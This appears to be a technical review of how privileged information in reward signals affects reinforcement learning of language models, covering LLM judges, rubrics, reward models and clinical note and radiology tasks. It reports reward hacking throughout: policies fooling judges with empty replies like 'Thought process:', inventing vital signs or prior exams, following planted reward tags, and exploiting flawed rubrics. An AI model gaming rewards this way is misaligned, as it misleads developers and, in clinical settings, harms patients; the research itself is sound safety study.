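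The method needs a judge that can do the task and a final answer that a program can match exactly. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse when it answered first, because most of its own solutions were wrong. A clinic note has no single final answer, and Zhou leaves open-ended outputs to future work.

### Judges that see too little

A judge can also lack part of *x* itself. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examines the code behind a 2025 paper, which reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models better at convincing people but not more often right. In one of that paper's tasks, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice.

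The critics found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could score the argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy did receive the story, but the code cut it to 482 tokens. When the critics gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. In the critics' rerun, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

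They then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could hold it, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed around 50%, which is chance.

In their summary, the critics attribute the misleading behaviour entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment doesn't support that. When they kept the newer model and shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy learned so little, but something else, perhaps the older model, contributed to the fall in accuracy.

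The original authors replied that limited information was part of the design, since human judges in earlier work had not been given the whole story either. The critics responded that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. The critics reran only one of the paper's settings and did not repeat its experiments with people, so the broader claim about misleading humans remains open.

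The story belonged in *x*, so giving it to the judge leaks nothing as long as the policy gets it too. But restoring it only for the judge would have made the reward depend on events in the part of the story that the policy never received.

### When a judge does well without the answer

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) give the strongest evidence that a judge can work without a reference answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and changed only the reward. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, reads a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct, which serves as the reward. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a separate test.

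| Reward | Trained on the full problem set | Trained only on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | not run |
| Judge without a reference | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Answer key, plus the judge's partial credit for failed attempts | not run | 75.7% |

On the full set, the judge matched the answer key, but it still relied on labels. The researchers had adjusted its probabilities once, using 1,024 marked answers from other models, so that answers it rated 80% likely to be correct would be correct about 80% of the time.

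On the hard set, the 1,758 problems that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts, the judge trailed by 1.2 points. This could be chance, since there was only one training run per reward, but the judge's scores suggest a cause. The judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. After partial credit for progress was added, correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas an answer key gives 1 and 0. The training method subtracted the group's average without dividing by the spread, so the smaller difference pushed the policy less strongly towards correct answers.

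This judge read the policy's answer without first committing to its own, as in the setup that failed badly in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Yet it showed no sign of being gamed, and it accepted 9–10% of wrong answers on the hard problems throughout training. The size difference between judge and policy probably matters a lot, and the short training runs of 50 to 100 steps may too. Zhou's results also vary, since only three of five runs with a Gemma model developed the inflated pass rate.

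A reference seems unnecessary when the judge is much stronger than the policy and can solve the problems itself. It helps most when the judge cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones without it. On tasks with hidden facts, these are also the cases where a reference is most likely to contain information that the policy had no access to.

### A reference does not make a judge sound

A judge can reward a response that contains no answer, even when the judge's prompt includes the correct one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, as reported in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the policy's output, and had to decide whether the output matched the reference. The policy ended up writing fewer than 30 tokens, typically only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:",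 and the judge kept marking these replies correct.

They then tested ten such empty replies on a range of judges. On a set of general questions, "Thought process:" passed as correct 67% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B, 29% with GPT-4o, 3.4% with OpenAI's o1 and 0.5% with Claude 4. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the wide range of error rates shows that the fault is not inherent in judging.

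To stop judges from accepting empty replies, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 20,000 extra examples, each containing the first sentence of a solution and the label "no". This judge accepted almost none of the empty replies and still agreed closely with human graders. Asking an ordinary judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, did not reliably help.

Removing the question from the prompt helped, so an extra field can make a judge worse even when it reveals nothing about the answer. Perhaps a judge given both a question and a matching reference tends to check them against each other and overlook the output.

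The empty replies contained no hidden fact, so this failure is not answer leakage. A developer who sees a suspicious rise in reward should therefore read some outputs before concluding that the reference caused it.

### How a hidden fact becomes a criterion

A rubric can leak a reference answer into the reward even if the judge never sees the reference. Suppose a model writes a rubric from the doctor's filed note and includes "Records the raised blood pressure, 5 points". The judge, without seeing the doctor's note, then awards 5 points for recording a reading that nobody spoke aloud. A rubric writer with access to the patient's later record could even require something that had not yet happened at the time of the visit.

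In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for about 110,000 questions and published their prompts. The rubric writer receives a question and a reference answer, and is instructed to treat the reference as "authoritative context, not content to be copied". The marking prompt contains only the conversation and one criterion.

Two of the generation rules can conflict. One sensibly requires the rubric to reward asking for key details missing from the question or stating assumptions about them. The other requires criteria that enforce clarifications and safety notes found in the reference but absent from the question. A clarification may be general advice that any competent answer should include, or a fact that only the reference's author knew. The rule doesn't distinguish between them, and the prompt includes no check that someone with only the question could meet each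 criterion.

The published medical example does not have this problem. A patient who has had ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. The rubric gives 8 points for linking the redness to the surgery and the time in a cast, which the question mentions, and 10 points for explaining the likely role of gravity and circulation, which is medical knowledge. A reference answer written from the question alone would naturally lead to criteria like these. The risk would be higher if the reference came from a surgeon who had examined the foot.

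Li and colleagues' choice about penalties would also matter with such a reference. Training with positive criteria alone gave a HealthBench score of 66.2, against 63.2 when the rubric included penalties, and they attribute the difference to the judge's poor accuracy on negative criteria. But without penalties in the rubric, the penalty *c* for a wrong guess is zero, so if any criterion depends on a hidden fact, guessing at it always raises the expected reward.

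Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give their rubric writer stricter instructions. It must use the source as the factual authority, name the source facts behind each criterion, and avoid "unsupported facts or clinical inferences". These rules should stop the writer from inventing requirements, but they may not stop leakage, because the writer is given the reference answer and annotations as well as the policy's prompt. A criterion could follow the rules by citing a fact found only in the reference.

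Their stronger safeguard comes at scoring time. For each criterion *k*, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1 and the reward uses the lowest:

$$\rho_k=\min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

Satisfaction measures whether the output meets the requirement, coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the permitted evidence backs it up. An invented blood pressure reading that matched the doctor's note could score 1, 1 and 0, and would earn nothing on that criterion, just as a note that omitted the reading would. Every note for the transcript would then lose the same points, and the loss would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A criterion that no note could honestly meet would therefore do little harm.

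Fan and Yoon introduced the three scores because ordinary judges gave credit for content that was missing from the response. In one case, a rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The response only remarked that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. To measure the problem, they deleted the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%.

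Removing the evidence checks from the full method lowered scores by 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 2.6 on another, with one training run for each version. The checks don't cover a smaller part of the reward, which comes from a second model that reads only the response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts in the reference. If the reference held a hidden fact, a response that happened to invent the same fact could earn credit on these questions, although the invention should also lower a separate score for how well the evidence supports the whole response.

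### Annotations as guidance

People's comments on earlier outputs are a looser kind of privileged information than a reference answer. In *PrivacyAlign*, annotators compared two emails or messages written for the same task and marked what each should have kept private and what each had left out. The judge is told that these comments are "guidance, not ground truth", that annotators can disagree or miss things, and that a new response may not share the faults of the old ones.

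The comments made judges agree more with each other. Tamber and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 on the question of whether a response disclosed something private.

Judges could agree with each other more simply because they all copy the same comments, so comparing them with the researchers' own careful labels on 30 tasks is more informative. Agreement with those labels was 0.45 without comments, 0.54 when the judge's prompt included comments on the other response for the task, and 0.59 when it also included comments on the response being judged. The last figure is partly due to the judge copying the answer from those comments. Tamber and colleagues rightly treat 0.54 as closer to what happens in training, where each new response has no comments yet.

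The annotated judge worked well as a reward. It began as a copy of the small model being trained, and training on its scores without the human comments made that model worse. With the comments, the share of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B's responses that neither disclosed private details nor omitted useful ones rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. The share reached 26.1% with a reward model that was trained on the same annotations but could not see them when scoring. The judges used for evaluation also read human comments on the test tasks, so some of the advantage could come from the similarity between the training and evaluation set-ups. But the trained models also improved on two outside benchmarks.

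The comments mostly work as an answer key. The agent already has the facts, and people's judgments show which of them it should keep private. But the comments may also leak information from a short story that annotators read about each situation. The task description in the judge's prompt contains the instruction, search results and memories but not the story, and the agent apparently doesn't see the story either. In one example, a health worker emails a school about a child's eye test, and the story mentions something that "must not reach school administration". An annotator who objects to a disclosure because of that line is relying on a fact that the agent may not have. The agent could often work out the same thing from the records, but nobody has measured how often.

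### Unsupported criteria without a leak

Criteria can be unfair even when the rubric writer never sees the reference. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces 169 tasks in which the question calls for a conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support, and an honest answer has to point this out. Each task has a certificate, a hidden list of what an honest answer may and may not claim. The rubric writers saw only the question and the documents, as an answering model would.

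One task asks for a definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The task's documents don't support one, because they report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a 100-point rubric that gave 20 points for answering "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed, and another 15 for avoiding any uncertain language. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining why the documents gave no figure scored 36.

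To test rubrics at scale, Qin and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read each rubric and write an answer designed to score highly. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked that answer and a prepared honest one. Claude Opus 5 separately used the certificate to check whether its answer made a forbidden claim. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

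Across 150 tasks, this happened to between 8% and 26% of the rubrics from each of eleven rubric writers. Claude Opus 5 did best and GPT-5.4-mini worst. On 45 tasks chosen because other rubric writers had already failed on them, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics written to follow the certificates were never exploited on those 45, so these tasks can be marked fairly.

Asking the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. Claude Opus 5's rate on the difficult tasks fell from 36% to 22%, GPT-5.6-sol's from 42% to 36%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 67% to 49%. With so few tasks, only Claude Sonnet 5's drop can be distinguished from chance. Developers may therefore need to filter individual criteria as well as improve the instructions.

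These rates measure how many rubrics an attacker can exploit, which differs somewhat from what would happen in training. The attacker could read the rubric, while a policy in training can discover the rubric's weaknesses only through trial and error, but the policy gets many more attempts.

The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for forbidden claims. Qin and colleagues took 45 of Claude Opus 5's rubrics, kept the same GPT-5.5 attack answers and scores, and changed only the checker. Claude Opus 5 found 33.3% of the rubrics exploited, Gemini-3.8-flash 66.7% and GPT-5.6-sol 75.6%. All three had the same certificates, and the other two also flagged the 15 rubrics that Claude Opus 5 flagged. A separate audit found that some of the prepared honest answers left out things their certificates required, and it is unclear which checker was most accurate.

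## Reward models trained on inputs that reveal the label

Training a reward model on inputs with a field that reveals the label can distort its scores even after the field is removed, whereas such a field affects a prompted judge only while it is in the prompt.

### How a revealing field gets in

Most developers fit a reward model to pairs. A person reads two responses to a prompt *x* and chooses one, *y*⁺, over the other, *y*⁻. The reward model *R* scores both, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the difference between the scores (the margin *m*) into a probability that the person chose *y*⁺:

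$$m=R(x,y^+)-R(x,y^-),\qquad P(y^+\ \text{chosen})=\sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Training minimizes the average of −log σ(*m*), which widens the margin *m* in favour of the chosen response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss trains the model to predict which of two responses to the same prompt should score higher, but does not directly train it to judge whether either is good.

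Other developers label each response separately, for example as accepted or rejected, and train the model to predict the label. In both cases, a template assembles the model's input. If the template copies every database column, the input may include something a person wrote after judging the response or learning the outcome.

| Field | Belongs to | What it lets a reward model do |
|---|---|---|
| Quality tag | One response | Rank responses by the tag |
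| Name of the source model | One response | Favour models that usually win |
| Annotator's comment on a response | One response | Copy the annotator's verdict |
| Acceptance flag on a paper | Every review of that paper | Guess labels across papers, or reward reviews that agree with the editors |
| Later document, such as a discharge summary | Every note for that visit | Reward notes that match later events |

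A field that all responses to a prompt share cannot rank them by itself. If a score is the sum of a term that depends on the response and a term that depends only on the field, the second term is the same for both responses in a pair. It therefore cancels from the margin, and pairwise training never reinforces it.

When raters label each review separately, a reward model can learn to predict the labels from the paper's acceptance flag alone. If raters approve 90% of the reviews of accepted papers and 10% of the reviews of rejected ones, a reward model that uses only the flag predicts 90% of the labels correctly. But it gives every review of a given paper the same score, so it would give GRPO no training signal.

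A field that is the same for every response can still affect their ranking, because its effect on the reward can depend on what each response contains. For example, if the input includes the acceptance flag, a reward model can learn to favour reviews whose recommendation matches the editors' decision.

### A constructed example

Suppose a hospital trains a reward model on pairs of clinic notes, and the exported text includes a line showing whether a senior doctor signed the note off. Exactly one note in each pair has the sign-off, and raters preferred that note in 95% of pairs. From the content alone, the model could identify the preferred note in 75% of pairs, and whether it does so is independent of whether the preferred note has the sign-off. The table gives the share of new pairs that each of three possible reward models would rank correctly.

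| What the reward model learned | Sign-off present | Sign-off missing | Sign-off always on the worse note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Sign-off only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Sign-off and content | 95% | 75% | 0% |

With enough data, logistic regression would learn the combined model, which weights the sign-off by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the content by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Its prediction would therefore follow the sign-off whenever the two disagree.

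Both models that use the sign-off score very well on held-out pairs that contain it. Without the line, the model that learned only the sign-off falls to chance accuracy, while the combined model scores 75%, the same as a model that never had the sign-off. Only moving the line to the other note reveals that the combined model depends on it.

The more reliably the field predicts the label, the more likely the model is to neglect content. For each pair, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin *m* has magnitude 1 − σ(*m*). If the sign-off were always right, the model could make every margin large from that line alone, and the gradient would shrink before the model had learned much else.

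The combined model may be unsafe as a reward, even though the policy's drafts come without a sign-off. If the sign-off is part of the note's text, the policy can write one itself, and a reward model that relies on sign-offs would give that draft a higher reward.

### Moving a tag to the wrong answer

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) found this combined pattern in real models. They fine-tuned three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset. Every training question had "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside the others, and the target was always the correct letter.

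When the researchers moved the high tag to a wrong option at test time, the tag-trained models chose that option on 97–100% of questions, compared with 12–16% for models trained without tags. With the tags removed, the tag-trained models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average, so a test without tags would have given little sign of the problem. Training with the nonsense tag "(Florp: 5)" had the same effect, so the word "Reward" was not needed.

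Jia and Wu also varied how often the tag was right, this time on multiple-choice school mathematics problems. Tag-following rose steeply once reliability passed roughly 90%. In this experiment, accuracy without the tag also fell, from 81–87% when the tag was right half the time to 32–41% when it was always right. The removal test therefore detects the damage on one task but not on the other, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

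One model trained on "Reward" tags also followed other kinds of tag. It chose a wrong option 86% of the time when that option had an "RM score" and 80% of the time when it had a "Quality: High" label. Telling it to ignore the tags corrected five of 300 answers. In another test, only 61 of 6,000 training examples had tags, and accuracy with a misleading tag was 48–50%, compared with 67–82% in separate runs without any tags.

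These experiments tested fine-tuned answering models. Jia and Wu did not train a reward model or run reinforcement learning, so the 97% figure does not apply to either. Their closest experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the answering model itself. Both candidate answers shared the tags in the prompt, but the tags pointed to one of them. After training, the wrongly tagged letter got the highest score on 81% of questions at one setting and 62% at another. A third setting gave no usable result.

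Reward models probably pick up the same dependence, because developers usually build them from the same kind of language model and train them with the same loss. It is unknown how strong the dependence would be. Some of the tendency may also exist before any training on tagged questions, since a model fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions followed the misleading tag 60% of the time.

A developer can avoid the mismatch by giving the reward model the same input fields in training and scoring. The reward model that Tamber and colleagues compared with their annotated judge never received the written comments, so its accuracy did not depend on a field that would be missing during scoring. Its best version predicted people's preferences on 83% of held-out pairs, up from 52% before training. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) instead includes a critique of each response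 in both training and scoring. A second model writes the critiques, so new outputs can have them too.

### When the source shows without its name

Information can remain in a reward model's input after the field that states it is deleted. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He et al., 2026) studies reward models for generated video, which usually learn from people's choices between videos by different generators. In existing benchmarks of such choices, the names of the two generators alone predict 74–78% of the choices.

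Some preference for certain generators is fair, because better generators make better videos. But in reinforcement learning every output comes from the same policy, so this preference does not help distinguish one output from another. VideoReward, a reward model trained on human choices, rated two generators in its training data above their human win rates and two generators absent from it below theirs. It scores the video itself, so it presumably recognizes how each generator's videos look.

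Reward models lose much of their apparent skill when the videos they compare come from the same source. Li and colleagues cut each video into six segments, shuffled them, and asked whether the original or the shuffled version was better. People picked the original every time, while VideoReward, the best of nine reward models on this test, picked it 60.8% of the time.

They then built 160,000 training pairs by altering videos in known ways, so no person had to label them. In most pairs, both videos came from the same generator. A reward model trained only on these pairs scored 60.1% on the benchmark with the unfamiliar generators, against VideoReward's 56.3%, though it did slightly to moderately worse on three other benchmarks. They also used each model as the reward for training a generator. In a three-way comparison, human raters preferred videos from the generator trained with the new model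 55% of the time, and those from the generator trained with VideoReward 43% of the time.

### Documents in the reward model's input

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) trained reward models with and without a document that every response to a query shared. They wanted a way to detect whether a company had trained on its customers' private documents.

They inserted a marker into 1% of the documents and added to the matching queries an instruction to include a certain odd string in the answer if the document contains the marker. Simulated raters accepted answers with the string slightly more often when the marker was present. The reward models learned from these accept-or-reject labels.

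For the reward models that received the documents as input, adding the marker raised the score of an answer containing the string by 0.48 on a question-answering dataset and 0.53 on meeting summaries. For those that did not, the difference was about zero, which is almost guaranteed because the marker appears only in the document. Withholding a field works for the same reason, since the reward cannot respond to a field missing from its input unless other inputs reveal the same information.

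The effect on the policies was much weaker. The marker raised the log-probability of the string by 0.08 and 0.12, making it about 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divide these numbers by the reward differences and conclude that 17–23% of the reward model's preference reached the policy. This is a rough guide at best, because log-probabilities and reward points are different units. The experiment also does not isolate the reward model's contribution, because the policies trained with document-reading reward models could read the documents too, while the comparison policies could not.

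Task performance barely changed, and an ordinary evaluation would have missed the string. On the question-answering data, even the test built for this purpose caught only 67% of the policies trained with documents, and it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. When the researchers marked 0.1% of examples instead of 1%, the effect nearly disappeared. A small leak in the reward model's data may therefore have little effect on the policy. However, the raters' bias here was deliberately slight, and a field that predicts most labels would probably have a larger effect.

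### A judge that sees later steps

Showing a judge a record of what happened next can change its scores a great deal, sometimes for the better. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* with JEV, a commercial model that returns choices or scores instead of text. JEV was not trained on the task, so the experiment isolates the effect of the extra information on its scores.

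The researchers took 167 recorded attempts at ALFWorld, a household game played through text commands. The attempts contained 2,849 actions, about 17 each. JEV scored whether each action helped, and the researchers ranked the actions within each attempt. Giving JEV each action's immediate result moved actions an average of 1.95 places from their ranking based on earlier steps alone. Giving it the whole attempt moved them an average of 3.30 places.

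In one attempt, the goal was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the player first put it there cold.

| Action | Score from earlier steps | With immediate result | With whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The later steps correct a real mistake here, but they also reveal that the mug has to be heated first, which a player can work out in advance. A reward model trained on whole attempts would not have these later steps when scoring unfinished ones, and the size of the shifts suggests that its rankings could change considerably.

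Liu and colleagues also tested whether the new rankings are better by adding JEV's scores to the GRPO advantages of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Ordinary GRPO completed 72.8% of tasks, a figure they took from an earlier paper.

| Question put to JEV | Earlier steps only | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Did this action help? | 78.3% | 82.9% |
| Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 69.3% |

When JEV was given the whole attempt and asked whether the task would succeed, it could largely base its answer on the ending, which is the same for every action in the attempt. Its scores averaged 0.63 for actions that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. When it was asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. The later information was useful only when the question required JEV to distinguish between actions.

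### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on a cue

When a developer cannot delete a cue, training can rely less on the examples that encourage its use. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for surface cues such as length, headings and a confident tone.

Before training, simple rules produce several edited versions of each chosen response, for example with the headings removed or repeated sentences cut. Checks on word overlap, and on numbers in mathematics and code, aim to keep the content intact. During training, the current reward model scores the originals and the edits. The method measures how far each edit moves the margin and whether it reverses the preference, and combines these into a sensitivity *s*:

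$$s=\operatorname{mean}\,|m-m_{\text{edited}}|+\mu\cdot(\text{share of edits that reverse the preference}),\qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s)$$

The constant μ sets the penalty for a reversal, and *w* is the pair's weight in the loss. If one edit lowers a margin from 2.0 to 1.8, then *s* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.8. If the edit instead lowers the margin to −0.5, *w* drops to its minimum of 0.1.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. In the test's hard pairs, the worse response tends to look better on the surface.

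| Reward model | Training | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

The standard 4B model did worse than chance on hard pairs, as one would expect if it relied on the cues. DynaCF raised its accuracy to chance, which is still poor. The method needs 12–13% more computation, and its weights have to be updated as the model learns. Computing them once before training gave 38.5% accuracy on hard pairs, below the standard method.

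DynaCF has not been tried on fields that reveal the label. A developer could adapt it by deleting or swapping a tag instead of a heading, but it would help only if some pairs lacked the tag or carried it on the wrong response. If the model relied equally on the tag in every pair, every weight would fall by the same amount and the pairs would keep their relative influence. If a field marks the right answer in every pair, the developer has to remove it from the input before training.

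## Clinical tasks: notes, scans and decisions judged with the later record

Hospitals already have written answers to many of the tasks that developers want clinical models to learn, such as radiologists' reports on scans, doctors' notes on visits, and charts showing what the team did next. These records are convenient references for a judge, but the people who wrote them usually knew things that the model won't know when it does the same job.

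### Comparing a scan with one the model never receives

Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged" or "new from prior exam". A model given only the current image cannot determine whether such a statement is true.

In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) trained RadTex, an early report-writing model, on chest X-rays and their reports. Of the reports it generated, 43.0% referred to an earlier exam that it had never received. After the team deleted sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the share of reports with invented references fell by 99.8%, while a score for naming the right diseases fell by 4.0%.

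The 99.8% figure is probably too high, because the same keyword search picked the sentences to delete and counted the references afterwards. A sample report from the final network still calls part of the chest "stable in appearance" and mentions a "residual" build-up of fluid, and both phrases imply an earlier image.

RadTex learned by imitating reports word by word, without a reward. A good imitator writes "unchanged" about as often as radiologists do for similar images. If a policy is instead rewarded for matching the report, its best strategy is to write "unchanged" every time the phrase is likely enough to raise the expected reward. The 43.0% therefore shows how much hidden information the reference reports contain, but it doesn't predict what reinforcement learning would do with them.

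Cleaning the reference reports worked less well in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 edited about 20,000 reports but removed only roughly 60% of the mentions of earlier exams. Further training an existing model on the edited reports reduced the lines mentioning an earlier exam only slightly, from 1.34 to 1.28 per report.

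DPO, which trained the model to prefer each edited report to its original, did much better. The setting that lowered the figure most brought it to 0.28 lines, but radiologists who reviewed 33 cases found serious errors in 85% of that model's reports, up from 64% before. Standard DPO lowered the figure to 0.42 lines and left the error rate at 64%.

The references also affected the evaluation. Banerjee and colleagues scored the models on how closely their findings matched the radiologists' reports, once with the original reports and once with the edited ones:

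| Model | Match with original reports | Match with edited reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.2005 | 0.1924 |
| After standard DPO | 0.1937 | 0.1932 |

The model that invents more prior exams scores higher against the original reports and very slightly lower against the edited ones. These differences are within the margin of error, but their direction makes sense. A judge that used the original reports as references would have the same bias.

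Another remedy is to give the model the missing information. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added earlier exams, other chest views, the reason for the scan and details of the technique to the training inputs. They trained one copy of MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, with this context and another without it, then tested both without it.

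The model trained without context used words that imply a comparison in 22.9% of its findings sections and 43.8% of its summaries. The model trained with context did so in 10.7% and 25.8%. Both had the same inputs in the test, so the difference comes from training. A model that has seen the earlier exams that such words refer to can learn to use them only when there is something to compare.

The count covers 33 words and phrases, including "recent" and "stable", so some of the uses may be legitimate, but a quarter of summaries is still a lot. The model that had the earlier exams in both training and testing scored 43.4 out of 100 for agreement with radiologists' findings, against 40.2 for the model that never had them. For the summaries, the scores were 57.1 and 52.7. This was again supervised training, but the remedy should carry over to rewards, since a fact that the policy receives is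 no longer privileged information.

### Two rewards for a visit note

A doctor's visit note used as a reference has the same weakness as a radiologist's report. One recent success with reference notes avoided this problem because of where the notes came from.

*Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) describes the winning entries by Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) in a competition to turn recordings of conversations into clinic notes. After supervised training, Olev and Alumäe used a variant of GRPO that samples eight notes per conversation. The reward measured the overlap between the medical terms in each note and those in a reference note.

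The training conversations are synthetic, and a system built on the language model Kimi K2, not a clinician, wrote the reference notes from the transcripts. Apart from that system's mistakes, the notes should contain only what a listener could learn from the recording, so they work as an answer key.

Notes filed by doctors would be riskier under this reward. If a note has *O* medical terms, the reference has *R*, and they share *T*, the overlap score is

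$$F_1=\frac{2T}{O+R}.$$

Suppose the policy adds one more term, which the reference contains with probability *p*. For a reference of fixed length, the expected score rises if

$$\frac{2(T+p)}{O+R+1}>\frac{2T}{O+R},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

TalTech's larger model scored 0.563 in the final test, which puts the threshold at about 28%. At that level, inventing a raised blood pressure would raise the expected score even if just three in ten doctors recorded one after similar conversations. Olev and Alumäe credit the score's penalty for surplus terms with stopping the policy from listing every plausible condition. The penalty does discourage unlikely guesses, but much of the effect probably came from using references written from the transcript.

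Jhaveri and colleagues used no reference notes. Their source-grounded reward is computed from the conversation alone, so an invented reading lowers the share of supported claims even if the doctor's own note contains it.

| | Terms compared with a reference note | Claims checked against the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Olev and Alumäe | Jhaveri and colleagues |
| Reward score before and after reinforcement learning | 0.496 to 0.547 (smaller model) | 0.732 to 0.782 |
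| Who checked for unsupported claims | Gemma 4 31B, against the transcript | GPT-4o, against the conversation |
| Unsupported claims before | Not reported | 15.6% |
| Unsupported claims after | 0.25% (smaller model), 0.08% (larger model) | 10.1% |

Both projects measured unsupported content, but their percentages are not comparable because they used different conversations, judges and ways of splitting a note into claims. TalTech's rates are impressively low, but without a figure from before reinforcement learning, we cannot tell whether the reward increased or reduced unsupported content.

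Jhaveri and colleagues do have that comparison, but GPT-4o also supplied the reward. On ACI-Bench, a set of conversations not used in training, unsupported claims fell by less, from 11.4% to 9.2%. GPT-5, the outside judge, also counted fewer invented statements in the trained model's notes, despite its near-even verdict on factuality. Neither team trained the same model on both rewards, so their results don't settle which reward leads to less invention.

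In the competition, entries with higher term overlap also had fewer unsupported claims, with a rank correlation of −0.93 across 21 entries. This supports using term overlap as a measure when the references come from the transcript. The relationship could weaken or reverse if the references were doctors' notes, because a correct guess about a fact missing from the transcript would both raise the overlap and count as an unsupported claim.

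### Invented vital signs without a hidden reference

A policy can also learn to invent findings when the judge has no hidden facts. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained Qwen3-4B to write notes from ACI-Bench conversations. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scored each note for completeness. Its rubric gave credit for documented vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, so notes with plausible invented readings scored well.

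This is a fault in the rubric, not answer leakage, so hiding information from the judge would not help. A developer who finds invented readings in the output needs to know which problem caused them.

Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge before using it in training. GPT-5.6 Terra, standing in for physicians, rated eight notes and flagged invented findings. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the rubric based on those ratings. The experiment compared two ways of choosing the eight notes.

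The sample usually comes from the untrained model. Only 1.6% of that model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight has about a 12% chance of including at least one such note. The rewritten rubric is therefore likely to keep the fault, and training will teach the model to exploit it.

The alternative, envelope sampling, looks for notes that training might make common. If π(*y*) is the untrained model's probability of writing note *y*, training on a reward *f* ideally gives

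$$\pi_f(y)\propto \pi(y)\,e^{\beta f(y)},$$

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward will be, so the method considers a whole set 𝓕 of rewards close to the current judge's. It samples each note in proportion to the highest probability that any of them would give it:

$$\rho^*(y)\propto\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\pi_f(y).$$

The researchers first train a model on the uncorrected judge and sample notes from it. They then keep or discard each note at random, but are more likely to keep notes that the model rarely writes. The sample therefore covers the faults that the current judge encourages, plus some that a slightly different judge might encourage.

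The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating by GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained on the judge repaired with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained on the judge repaired with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

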